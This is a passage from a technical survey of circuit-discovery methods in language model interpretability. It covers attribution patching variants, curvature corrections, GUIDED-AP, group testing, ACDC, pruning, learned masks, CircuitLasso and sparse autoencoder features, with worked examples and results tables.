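A method can find a more faithful circuit without bringing each edge's score closer to that edge's exact effect. All the activations move together along the route, so the gradient for one component also reflects changes in the others. Suppose that a in the example is the sum of two heads' outputs, p and q, each 1 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one. Noising p alone lowers the metric from 4 to 1.5² = 2.25, an effect of 1.75. The average gradient along the joint route is 3, so p scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and so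 does q. These scores add up to 3, the effect of noising both heads together, but each is below the 1.75 effect of noising one head alone. Capturing joint effects in this way may even help EAP-IG in faithfulness tests, which patch many components at once.

The blended embeddings also don't correspond to any real text, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP-IG still needs a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one.

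### Replacing the gradient with propagation rules

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the two forward passes and one backward pass of attribution patching but change how the backward pass treats nonlinear steps. Their method, relevance patching, borrows from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that explains a network's output by dividing it among the network's parts. Its rules aim to keep the total contribution the same from layer to layer. They produce a coefficient for each activation, which takes the place of the gradient:

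noising effect ≈ (c(clean) − c(corrupted)) · coefficient

The experiments used these rules:

- In layer normalisation, treat the scale as a constant.
- In a neuron's activation function, treat the nonlinear factor as a constant. GELU, the function in GPT-2, multiplies the neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that input, and the rule holds this number fixed.
- In gated MLP layers, which multiply together two signals computed from the same input, halve the gradient. Otherwise the product would count twice.
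- In linear steps, use the ordinary gradient.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also describe a rule that holds attention weights constant, but they did not use it in their experiments.

For GELU, the rule can reduce the gradient's error without removing it. The GELU curve is flat at an input of about −0.75, so the gradient there is almost zero. If the corrupted input is 2, the neuron's output changes by 2.12, but the gradient predicts almost no change. The rule uses a slope of 0.23 and estimates a change of 0.62, which is closer but still less than a third of the true value.

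The halving rule has a similar limit. If we treat a² as the gated product a × a, the coefficient at a = 2 is 2 instead of 4. The estimated effect of going from 2 to 1 is then 2, while the ordinary estimate is 4 and the true value is 3, so both estimates are off by 1. The rule would be exact if the corrupted value were 0, because the coefficient divides up the whole output and patching to 0 removes all of it. Patching to a value from another prompt removes only part of the output, so the rules do not guarantee a correct answer.

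Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the estimates are proportional to the exact effects, apart from a constant, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Each cell shows the correlation for attribution patching, then for relevance patching:

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
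|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

Relevance patching did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. The largest gains were for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable.

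Some of the original gradient estimates for GPT-2 Large may still have been useful, despite the large rise in correlation from 0.006 to 0.956. Large values dominate a Pearson correlation, so a bad estimate for one influential layer can bring it close to zero. The correlation also ignores scale, so doubling every estimate would leave it unchanged. The results were weakest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, and all come from a single task.

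The method needs no more passes than attribution patching, but a researcher has to choose rules that suit the architecture. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia 70M, it produced circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, so it can replace the averaging in at least some cases.

### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang keep the gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which describes how the slope changes along the patch. Let δ be the change in the component's output from clean to corrupted, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that output in the clean run. The corrected estimate is

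noising effect ≈ −g(clean) · δ − ½ δᵀHδ

The first term is the ordinary estimate. For M(a) = a², δ is −1, the gradient is 4 and the second derivative is 2, so the corrected estimate is 4 − ½ × 2 × 1 = 3, which is exact.

For a residual stream vector with 4,096 entries, the Hessian H would have almost 17 million entries, but the software can compute the curvature term without building it. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the resulting number in a second backward pass. This produces the Hessian-vector product Hδ, whose dot product with δ gives the curvature term.

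The same term provides a warning that an estimate may be wrong:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |first-order estimate|

In the example, the reliability score is 1/4 = 0.25. A score near 1 means that the curvature could roughly double the estimate or cancel it. For the saturated attention score that fell from 6 to −6, the reliability score is about 6, which correctly flags the estimate as unreliable. The correction is less successful. It raises the estimate only from 0.030 to 0.206, because the curvature at the clean end is also small.

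Zhang and Wang divide each such patch into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each one. Five steps give an estimate of 0.991 for the saturated score, close to the true value of 0.995. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K² if the curvature changes smoothly along the route.

They tested the correction on attention heads in models of up to 9 billion parameters. The errors below are for the five strongest components, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

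| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia 410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction worked well on IOI except in Pythia 410M, where a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. It hardly helped on factual recall.

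The factual results are puzzling. Both the multi-step correction and integrated gradients for separate heads should approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller, but in Gemma-2-2B they left errors of 40.7% and 40.6%. The two methods gave similar results that differed from exact patching, which suggests that much of the remaining error isn't due to curvature. The exact runs and the gradient methods may have changed the model in slightly different ways.

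### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang claim that most of the error comes from the downstream network. To support this, they tried correcting the estimates for neurons using only the curvature of the activation function. The error was over 750%, worse than with no correction.

Another of their results, however, indicates that most of the error for neurons comes from the activation function itself. The exact effect of patching a neuron is the same before and after its activation function, because the same output reaches the rest of the model. But in Pythia 410M, the median error of the ordinary gradient estimate was 35% before the activation function and 4% after it. Patching after the function therefore avoids the error it causes, with no extra computation. The local correction may have done poorly only because one curvature value describes the activation function badly over a large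 patch. The claim about the downstream network is safer for head outputs, which enter the residual stream without first passing through a nonlinear function.

The reliability score catches most bad estimates, but it also raises many false alarms. In Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of 3,600 head and neuron estimates, including 89% of all estimates with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

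The score already contains the curvature term, so anyone who has the score can make the one-step correction with a single addition. Applying the correction only to flagged components, as Zhang and Wang suggest, therefore saves little compute. The score is more useful for choosing which components to correct in several steps or patch exactly.

Computing the curvature for many components at once can also introduce an error. Zhang and Wang describe obtaining every component's correction from one shared Hessian-vector product, but this product also includes how each component's slope depends on changes in the others. In the example with two heads, the ordinary estimate for p is 2. A separate product for p lowers it by 0.25, to the exact value of 1.75, while a shared product lowers it by 0.5, to 1.5, which is the same joint share that EAP-IG gives.

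These cross terms can be much larger than the term the researcher wants. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured them for all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on IOI. For the median head, the cross terms' combined size was 77 times the head's own curvature. Computing a separate product for each head avoids the problem, but each product takes about as long as 15 exact patches, according to the same paper. Part of this gap arises because Zhang et al. ran the products one at a time and the patches in batches of 16, but a second backward pass also takes more arithmetic than a forward pass. Patching a particular head is a faster way to measure its effect, and the result is exact.

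### Learning from a few exact measurements

An exact patch gives a component's true effect and also shows how wrong the estimate was. If other estimates are wrong in a similar way, the researcher can correct them without patching those components. Zhang and colleagues built a method on this idea and called it GUIDED-AP. For a single prompt pair, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in a layer by attribution patching.
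2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch eight neurons from each group exactly.
3. Subtract each of these 64 estimates from the exact effect and take the median of the differences.
4. Patch another 192 neurons exactly, choosing those with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median difference to the estimates for all the neurons that are still unpatched.

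The 64 neurons need to be typical of the layer. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the median from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, which raised the error in eight of nine settings.

GUIDED-AP was tested on three layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons, using 100 prompts per task. The baseline used the same GPU time to run exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. GUIDED-AP's average error was 17% lower than the baseline's on IOI, 20% lower on subject–verb agreement and 26% lower on factual completion. It did better than the baseline on at least 96 of the 100 prompts for each task.

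They also tested Qwen3-32B, which has 25,600 neurons per layer. The same 256 patches covered only 1% of a layer's neurons but reduced the error by 14% to 18%. The three tasks had only 10, 31 and 40 prompts, however. Reaching the same accuracy by exact patching alone took 6 to 15 times as long. When they recalculated the reference effects with higher numerical precision in the final step, that range widened to 3 to 16 times.

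The error was already small before these reductions. On 30 of the Gemma IOI prompts, plain attribution patching had a total error of 1.47% of the total effect, and GUIDED-AP lowered it to 0.95%. Both GUIDED-AP and exact patching of the largest estimates found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The reductions would therefore help little if a researcher wants only a shortlist, but more if they need accurate values for thousands of neurons.

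The required accuracy matters too. To bring the average error below 1% on IOI, exact patching took 16.4 seconds per layer and GUIDED-AP took 2.1. On subject–verb agreement, exact patching of just 32 neurons was enough and took a third as long as GUIDED-AP.

### Correcting averages over many prompts

A component's error can also recur from prompt to prompt. In a second version of the method, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 calibration prompts and averaged each head's errors. They then added this average to the head's estimated average effect on 100 new prompts, without patching on those prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and by 79% in Qwen2.5-7B.

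The gain came from using the exact measurements to correct the gradient estimates. Using the average of those measurements alone as the estimate of each head's effect gave 6 to 15 times as much error. The correction also worked on factual completion, even though only 13% to 18% of the heads had any measurements.

The correction did not work everywhere, and it raised the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large, and its error on those prompts may differ from its error on others. They could not establish a clear benefit on subject–verb agreement.

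Calibration takes time, so it is worthwhile only in long analyses. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it saves as much time as calibration takes after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. They also used the calibration data to choose which heads to patch on later prompts. Where that helped, they project that recovering the calibration time would take between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts with the smallest number of patches per prompt. They calculated these projections from measured run times rather than by running analyses of that length. Most of the IOI experiments on GPT-2 small used between 50 and 1,000 prompts, and at that scale more exact patches would usually be a better use of the time.

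### Comparing the costs

The times below are for one layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B, averaged over 30 IOI prompts. The error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute exact effects. Zhang and colleagues did not include EAP-IG or relevance patching in this comparison.

| Method | Passes per prompt pair | Seconds per layer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0.29 | 1.47% |
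| Relevance patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | | |
| EAP-IG with m steps | m + 2 forward, m backward | | |
| Integrated gradients for separate components, 8 steps | 8 forward and 8 backward for each component | 147 | 1.31% |
| Curvature correction, one step | attribution patching, plus 1 backward for each corrected component | 18.7 | 1.32% |
| Curvature correction, five steps | 5 forward and 10 backward for each component | 169 | 1.31% |
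| GUIDED-AP | attribution patching, plus 1 forward for each measured component | 2.69 | 0.95% |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | attribution patching, plus 1 forward for each measured component | 2.61 | 1.29% |
| Exact patching of every component | 1 forward for each component, plus 2 | 125 | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues applied integrated gradients and the curvature corrections only to the 256 neurons with the largest estimates. The errors in those rows are similar and come mostly from the uncorrected neurons, so the table is a poor test of the methods' accuracy. The times are more informative, because they show that correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly.

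Exact patching is an important baseline for larger models too. Zhang and Wang rule out integrated gradients for separate heads on Llama 3.1 8B because it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. They report that the one-step correction takes 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task on their largest models. Exact patching needs a tenth as many forward passes as ten-step integrated gradients and no backward passes. Zhang and Wang used it to compute their reference values.

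Relevance patching and EAP-IG are therefore the practical alternatives to the ordinary gradient for a first ranking of every component. If the researcher then needs accurate values, exact patches are hard to improve on, and GUIDED-AP can extend their benefit to components the researcher has no time to patch.

All four methods approximate the effects of single components, and Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate single effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit. Even a perfect estimate would have the same problem with interactions as exact patching. In the example with two heads, the exact effects are 1.75 each and add up to 3.5, but noising both heads lowers the metric by only 3. Name mover 9.6 in GPT-2 small would also still appear harmful.

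## Searching for circuits with fewer interventions

Most runs in a sweep patch components that turn out not to matter. Group testing aims to rule out many of these components in a single run, so that the search takes far fewer runs.

If exactly one of 1,024 components affects the metric, a researcher can find it in 10 runs. The first run patches 512 components together. If the metric changes, the component is among those 512, and otherwise it is among the rest. Ten runs are enough because each one halves the number of candidates and 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

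If D components matter, at most D groups at each level contain one of them, and the researcher splits only those groups. The number of runs grows in proportion to D log N rather than N. Finding 100 important neurons among the 458,752 in the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier estimates takes at most 3,800 runs per prompt pair, because the researcher tests both halves of at most 100 groups at each of 19 levels. With 1,000 prompt pairs, that is about 4 hours of GPU time instead of 21 days.

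This estimate assumes that all the other neurons have no effect. In a real model, most components have a small effect, so the researcher has to choose a threshold and drop groups whose effect falls below it. If almost every group exceeds the threshold, the search takes about 2N runs, twice as many as the sweep.

### Opposite effects in one group

A group can also score close to zero when its members have large effects in opposite directions. In the IOI measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, noising the most helpful head, 8.6, lowers the logit difference by 1.214, while noising the most harmful one, 10.7, raises it by 1.249. If their effects added up, noising both would raise the logit difference by only 0.035, and a group test would discard both heads.

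The interaction between the two heads makes them easier to find. Once head 8.6 is noised, noising head 10.7 raises the logit difference by only 0.62, so noising both heads lowers it by about 0.59. In another group of heads, an interaction could just as easily cause a mistake in the search.

Redundant components produce the opposite pattern. A group containing both components of the OR circuit passes the test, but both halves fail after a split that separates the two. A researcher who notices this mismatch can detect redundancy they would have missed with a noising sweep.

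Replacing large groups is also unreliable because it puts the model in a very different state. For example, replacing the 26 heads in the IOI circuit can lower the logit difference by more than replacing all 144 heads in the model.

### Blocks, hierarchies and random subsets

Kramár and colleagues tested three group methods as alternatives to attribution patching. All three assume that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects.

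The "Blocks" method assigns components at random to blocks of equal size and patches each block once. It then opens the blocks in order of the size of their effects and patches every member individually. For one important component among 1,024, blocks of 32 take 32 runs to find the right block and 32 more to test its members. Larger blocks make the first stage shorter and the second stage longer. If D components matter and each is in a different block, the total is about

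N/B + D × B

where B is the block size. For 100 important neurons among 458,752, the best block size is about 68, and the search takes roughly 13,500 runs.

The "Hierarchical" method groups blocks into larger blocks and always tests the sub-blocks of the most promising block next. Kramár and colleagues used three sub-blocks per block. If only one component matters, a search with B sub-blocks per block takes about B × log_B N runs, which among whole numbers is smallest at B = 3. With B = 3 and 1,024 components, that is about 19 runs. Halving took only 10 runs because it inferred the result for the untested half, which is safe only if exactly one component matters.

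"Subsampling" patches a new random subset in every run, using a randomly chosen prompt pair. Each component has the same small probability p of being in the subset. The estimate for component c is

average effect of the subsets that include c − average effect of the subsets that do not

The other components in a subset add noise, but they appear about equally often on both sides of the comparison, so their effects average out. Each run therefore improves the estimates for all components. Suppose p is 0.03 and the researcher makes 10,000 runs, so each component is in about 300 subsets. If the subsets' effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.03. The researcher could then easily detect an effect of 0.3, but not one of 0.02.

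Interactions bias these estimates. If components interact only in pairs, the bias for a component is p times the sum of its interactions with all the others. Kramár and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.03 for p because larger values consistently did worse.

They also found a way to save runs without grouping when there are many prompt pairs. They patched each component on one prompt pair, fully measured the components with the largest average effects so far, then repeated the process on the remaining components with another pair. This finds components that have large effects on many prompts sooner than a sweep in random order does.

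Attribution patching outperformed the group methods on heads and neurons, but Kramár and colleagues still recommend the group methods for coarse units, such as whole layers at each position of a long prompt. The gradient is less reliable for these units, and a sweep may take too long. They suggest Blocks for a single prompt pair and Subsampling for many, because the compute needed for Blocks and Hierarchical grows with the number of pairs.

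### Bounding what a shortlist missed

Random subsets can also check a shortlist from attribution patching for false negatives, because the subsets include components outside the shortlist.

Kramár and colleagues use the subsets to put an upper limit on the largest effect the shortlist could have missed. For each remaining component, they test the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ, using

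t = (θ − |estimate|) / standard error

A large t makes an effect of size θ implausible. The reported bound is the smallest θ that the test can reject for every remaining component. In the invented example, a component with an estimate of 0.04 and a standard error of 0.03 has an upper limit of about 0.04 + 2.33 × 0.03 = 0.11 at 99% confidence. If the other remaining components all have smaller upper limits, 0.11 is the bound for all the remaining components. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error.

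The bound needs no correction for the number of components tested, because the procedure can miss a component with an effect above θ only by wrongly rejecting the hypothesis for that particular component. The number still matters because, among millions of components, some will have large estimates by chance, and these raise the bound until more runs bring the estimates down.

In tests on Pythia 12B with a shortlist of 1,024 components, the bound came close to the true size of a large false negative fairly early in one case. In another case, with many prompt pairs and no large false negative, the bound kept falling as the number of runs grew, and the check took far less compute than patching every shortlisted component on every pair.

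The statistics assume roughly normal data and little interaction, so the stated confidence is approximate. The bound also applies only to single-component effects, so a head with backups could fall below it and still matter.

### ACDC: pruning edges from the output backwards

Group tests give a list of components, from which a researcher still has to build a circuit. Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues proposed, produces the circuit directly. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output, trying to remove each edge into each node:

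```
kept = all edges
damage = 0

for each node, from the output back to the input:
    for each edge into the node:
        trial = run(clean_prompt), with this edge and all
            removed edges carrying corrupted values
        new_damage = KL(full model's output, trial's output)
        if new_damage - damage < threshold:
            remove the edge from kept
            damage = new_damage
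```

ACDC averages the damage over the prompts. An edge that fails the test keeps its corrupted value for the rest of the search, so ACDC measures each edge's effect given the edges it has already removed. A sweep over edges would instead restore each edge before testing the next.

ACDC still needs about one run per edge and prompt. It can skip some runs by working backwards, because the edges into a component can't affect the output once all its outgoing edges are removed. A search with 50 IOI prompts took 8 minutes on an A100 GPU when each head had a single input instead of separate query, key and value inputs. Some larger searches that kept more than 10% of the edges took several hours. A researcher also has to repeat the search to try a different threshold, but can apply any threshold to the scores from a finished sweep.

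On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. On IOI, with a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 in the known circuit.

The nine heads did not include the two negative name movers. ACDC found both at a threshold of 0.00398, but it also kept 443 edges and many heads outside the known circuit. When the metric was the logit difference, ACDC did not recover them at any threshold, because removing a head that lowers the score raises it, which counts as an improvement. The resulting circuit can prefer the right name far more strongly than the model does, so Conmy and colleagues favour the KL divergence.

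A circuit can closely match the one researchers found and still fail at the task. A small model that completes variable names in Python documentation had a mean logit difference of 0.48 between correct and wrong names. ACDC found a 34-edge circuit in this model that resembled the 37-edge circuit found by hand, but the logit difference was −1.7 for ACDC's circuit and −1.6 for the hand-made one, so both favoured wrong names. With a lower threshold, ACDC kept 258 edges and the logit difference rose to 0.58.

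The result also depends on the order of the tests. Suppose two edges enter an OR circuit, and either is enough to produce the output. Removing the first changes nothing, so ACDC discards that edge. Removing the second would now change the output, so ACDC keeps it. If it tested them in the opposite order, it would keep the first edge instead. Conmy and colleagues confirmed in a small transformer that ACDC recovers only one input to an OR circuit. For induction heads in a two-layer model, they got better results by testing the heads of each layer in ascending rather than descending order.

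Both ACDC's tests and the final check on the circuit are exact interventions. But an edge missing from the circuit may still affect the intact model's output, so ACDC finds one set of edges that preserves most of the output, not necessarily every edge that contributes to it.

Researchers have also used ACDC to study how a model completes sentences such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with the right pronoun, a behaviour without a known circuit. The node with the most incoming connections in the resulting circuit was MLP layer 7 at the word "is", an unexpected position. The researchers then checked the attention patterns in unpatched runs and used path patching to find further support for the route through this node.

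### Pruning heads before path patching

Accelerated path patching, introduced in *APP*, removes heads before the search instead of speeding up the tests. It borrows from pruning, which aims to make models smaller and faster by deleting parts with low importance scores. An existing method called FLAP scores heads from their weights and activations. The new version scores them from the difference between activations on the two prompts:

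score = |weight| × size of (clean activation − corrupted activation)

Computing the score requires only ordinary forward passes. A head with nearly the same activation on both prompts scores close to zero, even if it is very active. The formula resembles attribution patching without the gradient, so it measures how much a head's activation changes but not whether later components use the change.

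Pruning alone keeps more heads than necessary. For pronoun completion in GPT-2 small, path patching found a circuit of 5 heads that retained 74.7% of the logit difference. Contrastive pruning needed 38 heads, including those 5, to retain a similar share.

The full procedure therefore combines pruning with patching:

1. Prune once with the ordinary score and once with the contrastive score, stopping each time before a sharp drop in performance.
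2. Keep every head that survived either round.
3. Apply path patching to these heads only.

The ordinary score is meant to keep important heads whose activations differ little between the prompts. In tests on five tasks and four models with up to 7 billion parameters, the first two steps removed 56% to 74% of the heads, with an average of 65%. (56% is the lowest of the 20 values, although the abstract gives it as the average.) The number of sender–receiver pairs falls faster than the number of heads, so with 35% of the heads left, only about 12% of the pairs remain. The whole procedure used 60% to 93% less compute than path patching on the full model.

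The saving comes with a considerable change in the circuits. On average, they contained 64% of the heads that full path patching had found, and 72% of the heads they did contain were in the original circuits. The average share of the logit difference they retained fell from about 75% to 70%. These IOI results show how much this varies:

| Model | Heads, full search | Heads, after pruning | Logit difference kept, full search | Logit difference kept, after pruning |
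|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21 | 19 | 97.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 193 | 92 | 92.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62 | 36 | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 121 | 137 | 61.1% | 61.9% |

In the smaller Qwen model, the shorter search found a circuit of 36 heads that did as well as the original 62. Low overlap with the full search therefore doesn't always make a circuit worse, since the full search can include unnecessary heads. In GPT-2 Large, however, the heads that the shorter search missed clearly mattered.

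Path patching in the last step still measures causal effects. But the procedure discards heads without intervening on them, and no later step can restore them.

### Learning a mask

A researcher can also avoid testing edges or components one at a time by giving each a mask value m between 0 and 1 and training all the values together. The patched activation is

m × clean activation + (1 − m) × corrupted activation

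With m at 1 the component behaves normally, and with m at 0 it is fully patched. Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier method, subnetwork probing, to work this way. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

KL(full model's output, masked model's output) + λ × number of components kept

After training, they round every mask to 0 or 1, and the components whose masks are 1 form the circuit. A higher λ gives a smaller circuit. Each training step takes a forward and a backward pass however many masks there are, so the compute needed depends mainly on the number of steps. But every new value of λ requires another training run, and they used 32 values in one comparison.

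*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses edge pruning, a 2024 method that learns such masks for edges and has scaled to CodeLlama-13B, a code model with 13 billion parameters. The paper points out that the method needs one mask for each candidate edge, so the number of masks grows with the square of the number of components. The optimisation problem is also non-convex, so training can settle on a solution that is not the best.

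Conmy and colleagues compared their mask method with ACDC by the AUC for recovering the edges of known circuits (0.5 is chance):

| Task | ACDC, KL divergence | Masks, KL divergence | ACDC, task metric | Masks, task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.589 | 0.707 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.461 | 0.812 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.972 | 0.942 |

ACDC did better with the KL divergence, but the masks were more robust to a change of metric. These masks covered components, and a circuit included every edge between the components it kept. This puts the method at a disadvantage in a test on edges, so the table doesn't show how well learned edge masks would do.

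Training masks can also find circuits that the model does not contain. Conmy and colleagues shuffled a model's weights to destroy its ability to continue repeated sequences, then used each method to search the shuffled model for a circuit that reproduced the original model's output. The learned masks had some success, especially when the replacement values were zeros. A low final loss is therefore weaker evidence for a circuit if the masks could reach it in many ways.

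Once the masks are rounded, running the model with them is an ordinary joint patch, so the faithfulness of the whole circuit is a causal measurement. The individual mask values, however, do not measure individual causal effects. In an OR circuit, keeping either input preserves the output, and keeping both adds λ to the objective. Optimization therefore favours dropping one input, even though both may be active in the intact model.

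### Regression on recorded activations

Yin and colleagues remove interventions from the search altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model on many prompts without changing anything and records the activations. It then tries to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components. With X for the table of recorded activations and A for the table of coefficients, it minimises

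‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ × sum of |coefficients|

The objective is the squared prediction error plus a lasso penalty, which sets most coefficients to exactly zero. A nonzero coefficient from one component to another becomes an edge in the circuit. Only earlier components can serve as predictors, so every edge points from an earlier component to a later one.

CircuitLasso needs one forward pass per prompt and no backward passes. Its regression also takes compute, which grows roughly with the square of the number of recorded locations. Yin and colleagues can therefore guarantee that the method is faster than EAP-IG only under certain conditions, such as when the prompt is long relative to the number of locations.

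They tested it on 16 small synthetic transformers with known circuits and on an IOI case. The error is the number of edges by which the result differs from the true circuit:

| Method | Average error | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 edges | 33.7 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 edges | 49.1 seconds |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 edges | 16.3 seconds |

A nonlinear version lowered the error to 2.84 edges but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one. Missing edges made up 81% of the linear version's errors. Its accuracy is similar to that of the gradient methods, but all these networks are small, and Yin and colleagues did not compare it with exact edge patching or learned masks.

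A regression coefficient can be large even when there is no causal effect. Suppose component a supplies the same information to b and c, and c never reads b. If the researcher records only b and c, b will predict c well, and the method will draw an edge between them, even though patching b would leave c unchanged. Recording a as well helps, but if a and b are almost perfectly correlated, the regression cannot reliably distinguish their effects on c.

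CircuitLasso was also applied to learned features in GPT-2 small instead of heads, using sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or not. It connected a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words such as "himself". Yin and colleagues consider this a spurious correlation, probably because the two ideas often occurred in the same sentences. They describe the regression as a surrogate for the model's computation and warn against reading its coefficients as exact causal effects.

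The circuits can still be useful as hypotheses. When Yin and colleagues ablated the features in the grammar circuit, the results were similar to ablating features chosen by an intervention-based method. In another experiment, they used the regression to find features associated with gender in a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a biography. Selecting the features in Gemma-2-9B took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for the intervention-based method. After they identified the gender features by hand and set them to zero, the classifier was right 81.5% of the time on a balanced test set, compared with 77.1% for the other method. In both experiments, the causal evidence comes from ablating the selected features together, which doesn't confirm the individual edges.

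## Patching learned features

Even an exact patching score for a neuron may explain little, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe a neuron in Pythia 70M that activates at the beginnings and ends of sentences and on tokens with capital letters or numbers. They couldn't tell whether it conveyed profession or gender, even though it had a large effect on a classifier that predicts people's professions.

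The usual explanation is superposition. A model that represents more concepts than it has neurons can't give each concept its own neuron, but it can give each a direction in activation space, and these directions share neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with several meanings can also arise when there are enough neurons for every concept. Either way, a researcher who wants units with a single meaning has to look for directions. A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of them without a hypothesis about what to look for, which distributed alignment search requires.

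### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that a researcher trains on the activations at one place in a model, such as the output of an MLP layer. It writes each activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction of length 1, called a feature, and each f is a non-negative number that states how active the feature is on this input. The vector b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the features fail to reproduce. The whole set of features is the dictionary. Training minimises

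(length of ε)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term keeps most of the f values at zero. To noise feature i, the researcher changes its activation and leaves the other features and the error at their clean values:

patched activation = x(clean) + (fᵢ(corrupted) − fᵢ(clean)) vᵢ

Patching a feature differs from patching a direction because features are not perpendicular. Suppose v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = 2v₁ + v₂ = (2.6, 0.8). Setting the first feature to zero leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is the second feature. Removing everything along the direction v₁ would leave (0, 0.8) and so also remove part of the second feature.

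Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable neurons and features in Pythia 70M were, from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 33 and randomly chosen features 53. Among those that mattered most to the profession classifier, neurons averaged 36 and features 82. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have given different scores.

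A feature's label can still be wrong in a way that affects patching. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S. It may be inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for that word includes part of the general feature's direction. Noising the general feature would then have no effect on "short", even though the model still represents the first letter. Also, when researchers retrain a dictionary with a different random seed, often fewer than half the features recur, so a circuit of features depends partly on which dictionary they used.

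### Counting the features that matter

A dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions. For Pythia 70M, Marks and colleagues used one dictionary for the embeddings and one for each attention layer, MLP layer and residual stream. For Gemma-2-2B, they used existing dictionaries from the Gemma Scope collection.

| | Pythia 70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries | 19 | 78 |
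| Features in each | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Features in total | 622,592 | 1,277,952 |
| Active features per token, over all dictionaries | about 1,860 | about 7,800 |

The last figure for Gemma assumes 100 active features in each dictionary, the number Marks and colleagues aimed for when choosing among the available versions. Dictionaries from 2025 can be similar in size. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for GPT-2 small with 32 features for each of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, or 24,576 per layer. Another 2025 collection, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models.

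The number of active features determines how many patches a researcher needs. If a feature is inactive on both prompts, patching replaces zero with zero and can't change anything. For a pair of 14-token prompts in Gemma-2-2B that differ only at the tenth token, there are 17.9 million combinations of feature and position. Only the last five positions can matter, because activations at the earlier positions are the same on both prompts. With 7,800 features active per position on each prompt, at most 2 × 7,800 × 5 = 78,000 combinations can have an effect.

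Sparsity therefore reduces the sweep more than 200-fold, but the reduction is smaller over many prompts because different prompts activate different features. Even with sparsity, there are far too many possible edges to patch one by one, since 78,000 features form about 3 billion pairs.

### Sparse feature circuits

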